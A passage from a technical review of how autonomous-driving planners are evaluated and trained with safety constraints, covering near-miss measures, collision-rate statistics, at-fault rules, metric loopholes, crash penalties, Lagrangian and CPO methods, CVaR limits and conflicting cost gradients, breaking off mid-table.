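When a vehicle knocks someone over at very low speed, the fall can cause more injury than the impact. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* describes tests in which small robots and mobility devices knocked over dummies at no more than about 3 m/s. In 7 of 14 trials with a child-sized dummy, the fall onto concrete would probably have caused a serious head injury. A planner that treats a gentle nudge as harmless leaves out this risk, as does any formula based only on the first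 impact.

### Whether near misses predict crashes

Safety engineers study near misses because crashes are so rare that waiting for them would take too long. Many picture traffic as a pyramid, with crashes at the top, near misses below them and ordinary encounters at the base, as *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) shows. Working out yearly crashes from an afternoon's count of near misses would require the layers to have the same proportions everywhere, and *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) warns that the ratio is hard to keep stable. Researchers usually test near-miss measures by checking whether places with more near misses also have more crashes.

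Songchitruksa and Tarko proposed another route in 2006, using extreme value theory. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of ordinary high water. An analyst records the lowest TTC in each near miss and reverses its sign, so that larger values are worse and zero is a crash. The analyst then chooses a threshold u, such as −1.1 seconds, fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the values beyond it, and extends the curve to zero. The probability that a near miss beyond the threshold turns into a crash is

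$$R = \left(1 - \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where σ describes how spread out the values are and ξ how quickly the tail thins. The method needs no crash records, which makes it attractive for roads and vehicles that don't exist yet. It is also very sensitive. With u = −1.1, σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.30, about 3 near misses in 1,000 become crashes. Changing ξ to −0.35 cuts that to fewer than 1 in 10,000.

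Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic at five signalised junctions in Leeds. They simulated one hour at each junction five times, with cars controlled by a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They compared the predictions with police-reported crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, the predictions fell within the 95 percent interval for the real crash rate at all five junctions. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, the predictions fell within that interval at three junctions.

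This support is weaker than it looks because the five junctions had only 17 crashes in three years, which makes the intervals very wide. A junction with one crash a year has an interval from 0.2 to 2.9. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have scored five out of five. The method did give its highest prediction, 4.25 a year, to the junction with the most crashes, which had 2.67. The final step also has a problem, because the formula leaves out the number of near misses. Liu and colleagues multiply R by the hours in a year and divide by the hours observed, but twice as many near misses of the same kind ought to produce twice as many crashes.

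They also counted the crashes in the simulation itself, a result more useful to anyone reading a planner benchmark. Three junctions had none. The other two had 1 and 27 crashes in five simulated hours, which scale up to 1,752 and 47,304 a year. Traffic that produces fairly realistic near misses can evidently still crash at unrealistically high rates, probably because its training data contained almost no crashes. Two standard rule-based traffic models, run with their default settings, produced no crashes, but their predictions were unusable.

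The case against near-miss measures is strongest where pedestrians and cyclists pass close to traffic all day. In *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025) filmed nine junctions in Dhaka for two peak hours each. They counted about 141,000 occasions on which a vehicle and a pedestrian used the same spot less than 5 seconds apart. Police had recorded 36 daytime crashes with pedestrians at those junctions in five years.

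The junctions with more near misses didn't have more crashes. Abul Hotel had 29,744 near misses and 4 recorded crashes, while Motsho Bhaban had 8,662 near misses and 8 crashes. Across all nine junctions, the correlation between the two counts is almost zero. This is a weak test, because there were only 36 crashes, police records miss some, and the filming covered only peak hours. Still, the result is what one would expect if pedestrians and drivers in Dhaka are used to short gaps and have learned to manage ones that would alarm an observer in Leeds.

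Anowar and colleagues argue that standard extreme value estimates run too high in such places because they treat every risky crossing as equally hazardous. They subtract the junction's usual level of risk, plus a margin, and count only the signal cycles that exceed it. This necessarily lowers the predictions, but it also treats whatever is normal at a junction as safe. A junction where people are routinely in danger would get the same reduction as one where they are just used to passing close to each other.

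Any link between near misses and crashes in human driving may not hold for automated cars, because it reflects how people drive, including how often they fail to look and how late they brake. A planner that reacts in 0.2 seconds might repeatedly pass half a second behind cyclists without hitting one. Another might keep generous gaps until it meets a situation missing from its training, and then not brake at all. Near-miss measures are reasonable for comparing versions of one planner in the same simulated traffic, and for giving it feedback before it crashes. Estimating its crash rate from these measures requires evidence about that planner, which data on human near misses can't provide.

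### How sure an episode count can make us

The collision rate avoids this problem because it counts collisions directly. It is the number of test episodes that end in a collision divided by the total number of test episodes. It still depends heavily on how hazardous the episodes are and how many are run.

If episodes are independent and each has the same chance of a collision, the count follows a binomial distribution. For an observed rate p̂ in n episodes, an approximate 95 percent interval is

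$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Lian and colleagues report a collision rate of 9 percent for their own planner over 100 episodes. The normal approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.4 to 14.6 percent. Wilson's interval, which is more accurate for small counts, is about 5 to 16 percent. Their table prints the result as 9.00 ± 28.62, where 28.62 is the standard deviation of single episodes, each scored 0 or 100, and not a margin of error for the rate. Dividing it by the square root of 100 gives the standard error of the rate, 2.9 percentage points.

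The runner-up in the same table collided in 16.5 percent of episodes. A rate of 16.5 percent requires at least 200 episodes, so the planners seem to have been tested on different numbers of episodes. Even if the runner-up was tested on 200, a 95 percent interval for the difference between the two planners' collision rates just includes zero.

When a planner has no collisions, the formula above gives an interval of zero width, which is plainly wrong. The question then is how high the true rate p could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of a clean test. The chance of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5 percent gives

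$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the rule of three. A hundred clean episodes leave room for a collision rate of up to 3 percent, and a thousand for up to 0.3 percent. Showing that a planner collides in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes takes 30,000 of them without a single collision.

Comparing two good planners takes many episodes. If one collides in 1 percent of episodes and the other in 0.5 percent, a test needs about 4,700 episodes per planner to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

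These intervals cover only random variation between test episodes. Training also involves chance, so the same algorithm can produce a better or worse driver on another run. Testing a single trained network can't reveal that variation, however many episodes are used. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained each of their learned planners three times and reported the spread. More episodes also can't show how a driver handles other kinds of cyclist if they all contain the same three.

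### Which collisions count

Many benchmarks exclude collisions that the planner did not cause. The at-fault collision rate is the share of episodes with a collision that a fixed rule attributes to the ego vehicle. The rule in nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives in four cities, blames the planner for hitting anything stationary or in front, and for hitting a vehicle in the next lane during a lane change. As *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, it doesn't penalise a planner for being hit from behind or while standing still. Distelzweig and colleagues follow nuPlan in their own benchmark, BehaviorBench, and spell out the conditions:

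| Type of contact | At fault? |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle slower than 0.1 m/s | No |
| Other vehicle stationary | Yes |
| Ego vehicle closing in on a vehicle within 30 degrees of straight ahead | Yes |
| Contact from the side or from behind | Only if the ego vehicle is changing lanes |
| Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

Excluding some collisions makes sense because simulated traffic often repeats recorded movements and can't react. A recorded car will drive straight through an ego vehicle that has slowed down more than the original driver did. To measure how often this happens, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *AETHER*) ran four planners through 656 pairs of episodes, once with recorded traffic and once with traffic that brakes for obstacles. With the braking traffic, collisions that weren't the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions,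 and only 6 percent followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. At-fault collisions went from 113 to 139, a difference that could be chance. The total collision rate with recorded traffic therefore mostly measures the simulator's failure to make other vehicles react.

When other traffic reacts to the ego vehicle, excluding rear-end collisions from the at-fault count hides real danger, such as the collisions caused by a planner that brakes sharply for shadows. In the tailgating example from the discussion of dilemma zones, the ego vehicle braked at 6 m/s² for a cyclist, and the follower struck it from behind well before it reached the cyclist. BehaviorBench ends an episode at the first collision, so the simulation would stop before the car hit the cyclist, and the at-fault count would record neither collision.

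The rule has a more serious weakness at junctions, where failing to give way is one of the main mistakes a planner can make. If the ego vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car and is hit in the side, the ego vehicle would normally be blamed. Under the rule as written, the planner isn't at fault, because the contact came from the side and the ego vehicle wasn't changing lanes. The rule suits motorways and straight streets, where side-on contact usually comes from changing lanes.

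The rule in the last row of the table has the opposite problem and is too strict. Pedestrians and cyclists in BehaviorBench repeat recorded movements, so a cyclist may ride into the side of a car that wasn't in the original rider's path, and the planner still counts as at fault. This errs on the side of caution, but it means that an at-fault rate applies a lenient standard to collisions with vehicles and a strict one to collisions with everyone else. Publishing the total collision rate as well, broken down by who was hit and at what speed, would let readers apply their own standard.

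### Scoring well by standing still

A planner that never enters the junction has a collision rate of zero. Its time to collision (TTC) with anything in the junction is infinite unless somebody drives towards it, and it never has a post-encroachment time (PET). Any safety measure used alone therefore rewards doing nothing, so every benchmark must also require progress.

Distelzweig and colleagues give an episode a score of zero if the planner fails to reach its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and on keeping to the lane. Time isn't scored, so a planner loses no points for creeping to its goal just before the episode ends. nuPlan gives a zero for too little progress and compares the distance covered with the distance the human driver covered, but it still reports that its metrics reward conservative driving. In reactive traffic, a simple planner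 that follows its lane and keeps its distance scored 0.76, while a planner trained on human driving scored 0.67. nuPlan adds that the simulated traffic followed a formula similar to the simple planner's, which may have helped that planner.

Averages can favor a hesitant planner in less obvious ways. If a 10-second crossing contains one dangerous moment, waiting at the line for 20 seconds first cuts the average risk per time step by two-thirds, although the moment is just as dangerous. Lian and colleagues calculate the time to reach the goal only from successful episodes, so a planner that gets stuck half the time can still appear fast.

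A planner can also exploit thresholds by creeping. At 1 m/s, a car can come within 1.5 metres of a stationary cyclist before its TTC falls below 1.5 seconds, the threshold at which Lian and colleagues start counting risk. Under BehaviorBench's rules, a stationary ego vehicle is never at fault for a collision with another vehicle, so a planner could pull out in front of an oncoming car, stop, and have no at-fault collision when the car hits it.

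## Safety as a constraint on learning

A planner that learns from rewards will avoid collisions if the penalty for them is large enough. The designer has to choose that penalty, and the car will take dangerous risks if it is too small or may never enter the intersection if it is too large. The main alternative is to set a limit on how often the car may crash and let the training algorithm find the penalty that keeps it within that limit.

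### The price of a crash

Suppose a planner can cross a junction fast, cross it carefully or stay at the line. In this invented example, a fast crossing earns 10 points for progress and ends in a crash 5 percent of the time. A careful crossing earns 6 points and ends in a crash 1 percent of the time. The table gives the average score for each choice under three penalties.

| Choice | Penalty 50 | Penalty 200 | Penalty 1,000 |
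|---|---|---|---|
| Cross fast | 7.5 | 0 | −40 |
| Cross carefully | 5.5 | 4 | −4 |
| Stay at the line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the crash penalty is 50 points, the planner gains 4 points of progress per crossing by driving in a way that causes four extra crashes per hundred crossings. If the penalty is 1,000, it never enters the junction. Careful driving scores highest only if the penalty is between 100 and 600, and those bounds depend on crash rates that the designer doesn't know before training.

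A penalty inside that range can still fail, because an untrained planner crashes far more often. If it crashes in 40 percent of its attempts, a penalty of 200 makes each attempt worth 10 − 80 = −70 points on average, and the planner learns to stay at the line before it learns to cross carefully. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

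Published crash penalties have mostly been too low. Knox and colleagues could score nine reward functions from the driving literature, including one for a racing game. Seven of them gave more points to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The researchers also calculated how often a car would have to crash before parking scored higher than driving. Even under the strictest function, that crash rate was 2,000 times that of drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but no plausible error in it would account for the difference. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no standard from which a designer could derive the right penalty. Some researchers set it by hand, and others scale it with the speed of impact.

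The margin for error in choosing a penalty weight can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe zone. The robot accumulated massive penalties with a weight of 1, and it never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

Penalties can still produce a good planner. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with a simple reward on 300 million samples in the CARLA driving simulator. Their planner scored far above reinforcement learning planners whose rewards add up many terms. PPO failed to optimise a popular reward of that kind when they enlarged the batches, so some of the trouble blamed on penalties may come from rewards with too many terms.

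### A limit in place of a price

A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and danger apart. It adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary decision process, each with its own limit, and asks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k\quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,K$$

J_R is the expected total reward over an episode, J_{C_k} is the expected total of cost k, and d_k is the limit on that total. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, J_C is the expected number of crashes per crossing, and the designer can set a limit of 0.01.

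Most papers discount costs as they discount rewards, which loosens the limit. If every crash happened five seconds into the crossing, when a discount factor of γ = 0.99 reduces its cost from 1 to 0.37, a limit of 0.01 would allow crashes in 2.7 percent of crossings.

The usual way to solve the problem combines the reward and one cost in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

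λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ pushes the expression as low as we like. If a policy keeps to the limit, the lowest possible value is J_R itself, at λ = 0. The policy with the highest such minimum is therefore the best one within the limit.

Reversing the order of the two operations makes the problem solvable:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge0}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{\pi}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

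With λ held fixed, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier proof that reversing the order of the maximization over policies and the minimization over λ leaves the optimal value unchanged, provided that some policy stays strictly inside the limit. When the policy is a neural network of limited size, the values for the two orders are only approximately equal.

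To find λ, we move it in the direction that lowers the Lagrangian. The slope with respect to λ is d − J_C, so a step of size α against the slope gives

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

The multiplier goes up while the policy crashes too often and comes down when it crashes less often than the limit allows.

### PPO-Lagrangian, update by update

PPO-Lagrangian applies this rule to PPO. Each round starts with the car driving under its current policy. In Lian and colleagues' setup, it drives for 200,000 steps, or about 670 crossings of 15 seconds each.

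The algorithm then estimates two advantages for every step: the reward advantage of plain PPO and its counterpart for cost, which comes from a separate value network. Lian and colleagues combine the two as follows, leaving out the priority weights that their own planner adds:

$$\hat{A}=\frac{\hat{A}^R-\lambda\,\hat{A}^C}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose pulling out in front of a cyclist has a reward advantage of 4 and raises the chance of a crash by 0.03. With λ = 100, the numerator is 4 − 3 = 1, so training makes the action more likely, but with λ = 200 it is 4 − 6 = −2, so training makes it less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with λ.

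The algorithm then updates the policy using PPO's clipped objective, with the combined advantage in place of the ordinary one. Last, it averages the cost per episode over the batch and adjusts the multiplier.

The table shows how the multiplier changes for the invented junction. The limit is 0.01 crashes per crossing, the multiplier starts at 0, and the step size is 500. The policy crosses fast at first.

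| Update | Crashes per crossing | Above the limit by | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 40 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 60, 80, 100, 120 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 130 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0 | 130 |

The policy doesn't change until the multiplier passes 100, the penalty at which careful driving becomes the better choice. The policy then shifts over two updates, and the multiplier stays at 130. If the crash rate fell to 0.004, the next update would lower the multiplier by 3.

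Real measurements are noisier. A batch of 670 crossings at a true crash rate of 0.01 contains about seven crashes, give or take five, so the multiplier keeps changing even when the policy is exactly at the limit.

The scale of the costs matters too. With the step size of 0.035 that Lian and colleagues use, the multiplier in the example would rise by only 0.0014 per update and take about 71,000 updates to reach 100. They count each collision as 50 instead of 1, which cuts the number of updates needed for the same penalty to 29. Their whole training run allows only 20 updates, but the early ones are much larger because an untrained planner crashes so often.

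The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it reacts late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare it to the integral term in a heating controller, which adds up past errors and tends to overshoot. They add one term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. This gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, but *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from the ordinary rule even after considerable tuning.

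Researchers are still trying to reduce the overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and includes both earlier rules as special cases. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the Lagrangian itself. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier λ, so the exact solution for λ is either zero or the largest value allowed, even with a perfect cost estimate. Adding a squared term makes λ rise smoothly once the cost passes the limit.

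### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the best new policy π close to the current one, π_k, that also keeps to the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

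A and A_C are the reward and cost advantages under the current policy, averaged over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take. The left side of the first condition is the predicted cost of the new policy. D_KL measures how much the action probabilities have changed, and δ is the limit on that change.

CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and solves the simplified problem, which gives a new multiplier for each update. It then shortens the step if the predicted cost is still too high. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO leaves the reward out of that update and only reduces the cost.

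On the simulated robots, CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a multiplier carried over between updates often corrected too much or too little. In one run, the multiplier method did well until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and its costs rose too quickly for the multiplier to adjust.

CPO also comes with a guarantee. If the current policy is within the limit, the next one satisfies

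$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, a common setting, the last term is 1,400 times ε. If the new policy changed the risk of a crash by at most one percentage point in any state, the bound would permit 14 crashes per crossing above the limit. A crossing ends at the first crash, so the guarantee rules out nothing here.

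CPO has done poorly at simulated intersections. In tests by Lian and colleagues, it crashed in 34 percent of episodes, compared with 23 percent for PPO-Lagrangian, although there were so few episodes that the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason is that CPO's cost condition has no effect until an update would cross the limit, as *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) points out. The policy can therefore move straight to the limit, where a small error in the estimated cost puts it over.

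### One crash in a hundred crossings

A car that just met a limit of 0.01 crashes per crossing and crossed 50 junctions a day would crash about every other day. The obvious remedy is a much lower limit, but crashes would then be too rare to count reliably during training. If the limit were one crash in 100,000 crossings, a policy exactly at the limit would crash about once in 150 batches, and a full training run of some 13,000 crossings would probably contain no crashes. The multiplier would then have no crashes to respond to. Designers therefore also limit near misses, although the link between near misses and crashes is uncertain for automated cars.

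An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If one cyclist in a hundred pretends to yield, a planner that hits every such cyclist and no one else still meets the limit of 0.01.

The Lagrangian method also guarantees that the limit is met only after training has converged. Crashes in simulation hurt nobody, so the bigger concern is that training may end before it converges. Lian and colleagues limit the average collision cost to 0.1 for each of three road users. Each collision has a cost of 50, so each limit allows one collision in 500 crossings. The limits influenced training, but the finished planner still has a 9 percent collision rate. If an episode's cost is a simple total, that rate gives an average cost of 4.5, about 15 times the combined limit of 0.3.

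### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) deals with the uneven distribution of risk by limiting the average over the worst cases. For the worst share β of episodes it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\right\}$$

The minimizing η is the cost that only the worst share β of episodes exceeds. Suppose the cost measures how dangerous each crossing was. One planner scores 0.3 on every crossing, and another scores 0 on 99 crossings and 30 on the hundredth. Both average 0.3, but over the worst tenth of crossings the first still averages 0.3 while the second averages 3, so only the first meets a CVaR limit of 1.

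A tail constraint, which limits the average cost over the worst outcomes, works only if the cost reflects how severe a crash is. If every crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a crash rate of 0.01 gives an average cost of 0.1 over the worst tenth of outcomes, so limiting that average to 0.1 is the same as limiting the crash rate to 0.01. The cost therefore needs to distinguish minor contact from a fatal impact, but the severity formulas in use do that badly for cyclists.

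*Saute RL* reports how much the highest safety costs can differ from the average. It trained several methods on a Safety Gym task in which a small simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, and measured the safety cost during training. The 99th percentile is the cost that only one episode in a hundred exceeds.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
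| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with CVaR | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The CVaR method cut the average cost by more than 90 percent and reduced reward by about 7 percent, but one episode in a hundred still went badly. Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget shrinks. This helps with costs that build up, such as time spent too close to pedestrians, but it can't help much with a crash, which uses up the whole budget at once.

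A stricter constraint forbids every episode from exceeding the cost limit. According to *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), this amounts to an infinite penalty on any episode whose accumulated cost passes the limit. At a junction where a cyclist might do something unexpected at any time, the only policy that satisfies such a constraint may be to stay at the stop line. Run-time checks that override dangerous actions are another way to rule out violations.

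### Whether the multiplier is only a penalty

Once the multiplier in the example has settled at 130, it acts as a fixed penalty of 130 points per crash. A designer who set the penalty to 130 from the start would have got the same careful driver, apart from any trouble early in training, so it is fair to ask what adjusting the multiplier during training achieves.

A constraint lets the designer state the requirement in units that other people can judge, such as one crash in a hundred crossings. A regulator could hardly assess a penalty of 130 points. The requirement also stays the same when the rest of the reward changes. If the team doubles the points for progress, careful driving needs a penalty between 200 and 1,200, and the old penalty of 130 produces a fast driver. With a constraint, the team keeps the limit of 0.01 and training finds the new penalty.

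The multiplier can also recover from a bad start. An untrained planner that crashes in 40 percent of its attempts pushes the multiplier from 0 to 195 in one update, high enough to keep the car waiting at the line. With a fixed penalty, the car might stay there permanently. With the multiplier, the crash rate drops to zero while the car waits, so the multiplier falls by 5 per update. After 34 updates it reaches 25, and entering the junction again earns more reward than waiting. The recovery is slow because the crash rate can be far above a small limit but only slightly below it.

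Some constrained problems have no suitable fixed penalty. If the limit at the invented junction were 0.02, the best policy would cross fast a quarter of the time and carefully the rest of the time. A penalty below 100 makes the planner always cross fast, and a penalty between 100 and 600 makes it always cross carefully. At exactly 100, every mixture of the two scores the same. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the general point using the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places.

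Their result also counts against the multiplier method, which may not converge to a correct policy in such cases. With the limit at 0.02, the multiplier rises by 15 whenever the policy crosses fast and falls by 5 whenever it crosses carefully, so it hovers around 100. The crash rate averaged over many updates meets the limit, but training may end on a policy that crashes in 5 percent of crossings. Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the policy is in use. On real streets, a fleet trained this way would drive faster after each week without a crash until it crashed again.

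The multiplier has its own settings to choose. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000, their simplest robot stayed within its limit but earned much less reward. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that results depend heavily on the step size. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the multiplier's maximum value. A simulated drone incurred 13 times the permitted cost with a maximum of 2, but stayed within the limit with a maximum of 5. These settings are easier to get right than a penalty, because a poor choice often shows up as a missed limit during training.

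### Constraints at the intersection, 2021 and 2025

An early planner for mixed traffic, described by Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2021) in *Integrated Decision and Control at Multi-Lane Intersections with Mixed Traffic Flow*, constrained the distances between the ego vehicle and other road users. It covered each car and bicycle with two circles and each pedestrian with one, and required the ego vehicle's circles to stay clear of all the others over the next 2.5 seconds. The minimum distance between the centres of two circles was the sum of their radii, so a pedestrian got no more clearance than a car.

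During training, Jiang and colleagues penalised each breach in proportion to the square of the shortfall, multiplied by a factor that rose on a fixed schedule, whereas a Lagrange multiplier rises only while the policy breaks the limit. A safety check then replaced any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The network chose an action within 10 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 for a conventional optimiser. This is a hundredfold gain, although the paper describes it as three orders of magnitude. Jiang and colleagues showed sample drives through dense simulated traffic but gave no collision rate, so their planner is hard to compare with later ones.

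*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the constraint to each action as well as to the training. It starts from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored past steps and encourages the policy to stay somewhat random. Two extra networks, called safe critics, each estimate the future cost of an action, and the planner uses the higher estimate. To calculate the cost, the method projects every vehicle's path at its current speed and rate of turn, enlarges the vehicles' outlines by 20 to 50 percent and checks for overlaps.

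A Lagrangian step trains the policy to keep the estimated cost below 0.05. When an action's estimated cost still exceeds that threshold, the planner corrects the action using what the paper calls cyclic gradient iteration. Each iteration adjusts the acceleration and steering slightly to lower the estimate while staying close to the original action, and the planner repeats this up to 50 times. If the estimate is still too high, the car acts anyway. The correction also depends on the accuracy of the safe critics, which learn from the same simulated traffic as the policy.

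The planner also has an attention mechanism, a network component that gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most for the crossing. Leng and colleagues tested each planner in 500 episodes per manoeuvre at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision or off the road.

| Planner | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn | Average |
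|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38.4 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 25.9 |
| PPO with a safety penalty | 31.4 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| SAC with a safety penalty | 17.6 | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 17.4 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| Safe critics and correction, no attention | 13.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Attention, no safe critics | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Full planner | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The full planner failed to finish in time in only 0.5 percent of episodes, so its low crash rate did not come from waiting. Comparing its 1.6 percent crash rate with SAC-Lagrangian's 12.6 percent overstates the effect of the constraint, because none of the first four planners, including SAC-Lagrangian, has the attention mechanism. At this junction, attention improved safety more than replacing the safety penalty with a Lagrangian constraint did. Attention alone lowered the crash rate to 4.3 percent, and the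 safe critics and correction lowered it further to 1.6 percent. Switching to the Lagrangian constraint, with nothing else added, lowered the average only from 13.7 to 12.6 percent, a difference well within the spread between training runs.

The test involved only cars programmed to yield by priority. Leng and colleagues name cyclists and pedestrians as future work, but their cost function would need to change first. It divides the sum of predicted collisions by the number of vehicles nearby, so an imminent collision counts a tenth as much with ten vehicles nearby as with one.

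## When protecting one road user endangers another

In the left turn, the ego vehicle can hit the cyclist, and the driver behind can hit the ego vehicle. To limit each of these dangers, a designer has to give every road user a separate cost with its own multiplier. But when the driver behind is tailgating, braking for the cyclist lowers the cyclist's cost and raises that driver's, so the two costs push training in opposite directions.

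### Updates that cancel

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the policy network. It gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity such as the expected reward. With K costs, Lagrangian training follows the sum

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\nabla_\theta J_R-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\nabla_\theta J_{C_k}$$

where J_R is the expected reward, J_{C_k} is the expected cost for road user k, and λ_k is that cost's multiplier.

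Suppose the policy had only two adjustable numbers: how hard the car brakes when a cyclist appears ahead, and how far it steers towards the next lane. To lower the cyclist's cost, training would change them by a = (3, 1), mostly more braking. To lower the follower's cost, it would change them by b = (−2, 1), which is less braking and a little more steering. The cosine of the angle between the two updates shows how far they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite:

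$$\cos\varphi=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{3\times(-2)+1\times1}{\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{5}}\approx-0.71$$

The sum of the two is (1, 2), so braking increases by only a third as much as it would from the cyclist's cost alone. The cost for a car alongside might add (0, −2), which opposes steering and brings the total to (1, 0). Through gradient cancellation, three updates of lengths 3.2, 2.2 and 2 have combined into one of length 1.

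Lian and colleagues tracked these cosines while training an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian planner and found that they were often negative for some pairs of costs. They argue that such conflicts leave the planner stuck or switching back and forth between two behaviours.

Gradients can have a negative cosine even when training is working well. At the best policy within the limits, the weighted gradients balance exactly, so the policy stops changing. Cancellation does harm when the weights are wrong for the situation, and an ordinary multiplier is a crude weight. It changes once per batch and is the same for a step on an empty road as for a step half a second before an impact. Ordinary training still responds to sudden danger because the cost advantage varies from step to step, but the response is only proportional to that advantage.

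### A weight for each danger

The planner that Lian and colleagues propose, BAP-SRL, adds a second weight that varies from step to step. BAP stands for Bayesian adaptive priority. For each constraint k the method imagines a hidden yes-or-no fact, whether that constraint is critical at this moment, and the weight is the probability that it is:

$$w_k=\sigma\big(\underbrace{\alpha\ln(\lambda_k+\epsilon)+\rho_k}_{\text{prior}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\Delta_k}_{\text{evidence}}\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

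The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prior combines the logarithm of the multiplier, which reflects how hard the limit has been to meet so far in training, with a fixed priority ρ_k that the designers choose for each type of road user. They set it to 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. The constant ε only prevents a logarithm of zero, and α is 1.

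The evidence comes from the present step:

$$\Delta_k=\eta\,\max(0,\,C_k-d_k)+\hat{A}^{C_k}$$

C_k is the cost at this step, d_k is the limit, and Â^{C_k} is the cost advantage, which estimates how much more dangerous the action is than what the policy usually does. With η = 0.01 and β = 3, a collision adds 1.5 to the evidence, because its cost of 50 exceeds the limit of 0.1 by 49.9.

Take a multiplier of 0.5 and evidence of 1.5 for all three road users. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69.

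| Road user | Fixed priority | Prior plus evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
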